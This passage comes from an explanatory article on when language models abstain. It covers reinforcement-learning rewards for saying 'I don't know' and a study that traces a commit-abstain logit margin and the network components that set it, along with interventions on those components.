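The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, they taught the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. After reinforcement learning at r = −0.5, the model was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the wrong answers while lowering accuracy by about 10 points, compared with the untrained model. But the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, at r = −0.25, was right on 66% and wrong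 on 34%, and its average reward was 0.32, against −0.11 for the model that had learned to abstain.

### Where the model decides to answer

A model may fail to abstain because it can't tell that a question is unanswerable, or because it doesn't use that information. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They took the logits just before the first word of the answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention from the highest among all other tokens. The sign of this difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

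The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had information about which questions were answerable. But the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions. As with image classifiers, the ranking was better than the decisions. The models also wrongly abstained on 32% of the answerable questions, so their problem was not simply that they answered too often.

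The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that determine the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to every part and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The training also pushed all the gates open in one run and closed in another. Parts whose gates resisted this push made up a median of 5.2% of the network. Among these parts, those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal for abstaining often comes too late, and is too weak, to reverse the tendency to answer.

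Their interventions only partly fit this account. Removing the parts that promote abstention made the models answer more, as expected, but so did removing the parts that supposedly promote answering, which also lowered AUROC by 0.17. The second group seems to carry much of the information that distinguishes the two kinds of question, so it does more than promote answering. Strengthening the parts that promote abstention cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, much as moving a threshold would.

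A small network trained on the contributions of all these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin. It also cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. Some of that gain may come from a better threshold, since the researchers tuned the small network's threshold but kept the margin's at zero.

The study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, not wrong answers to answerable questions, such as questions about an obscure person's birthday. It also doesn't compare training losses, so it can't show whether cross-entropy causes the pattern.
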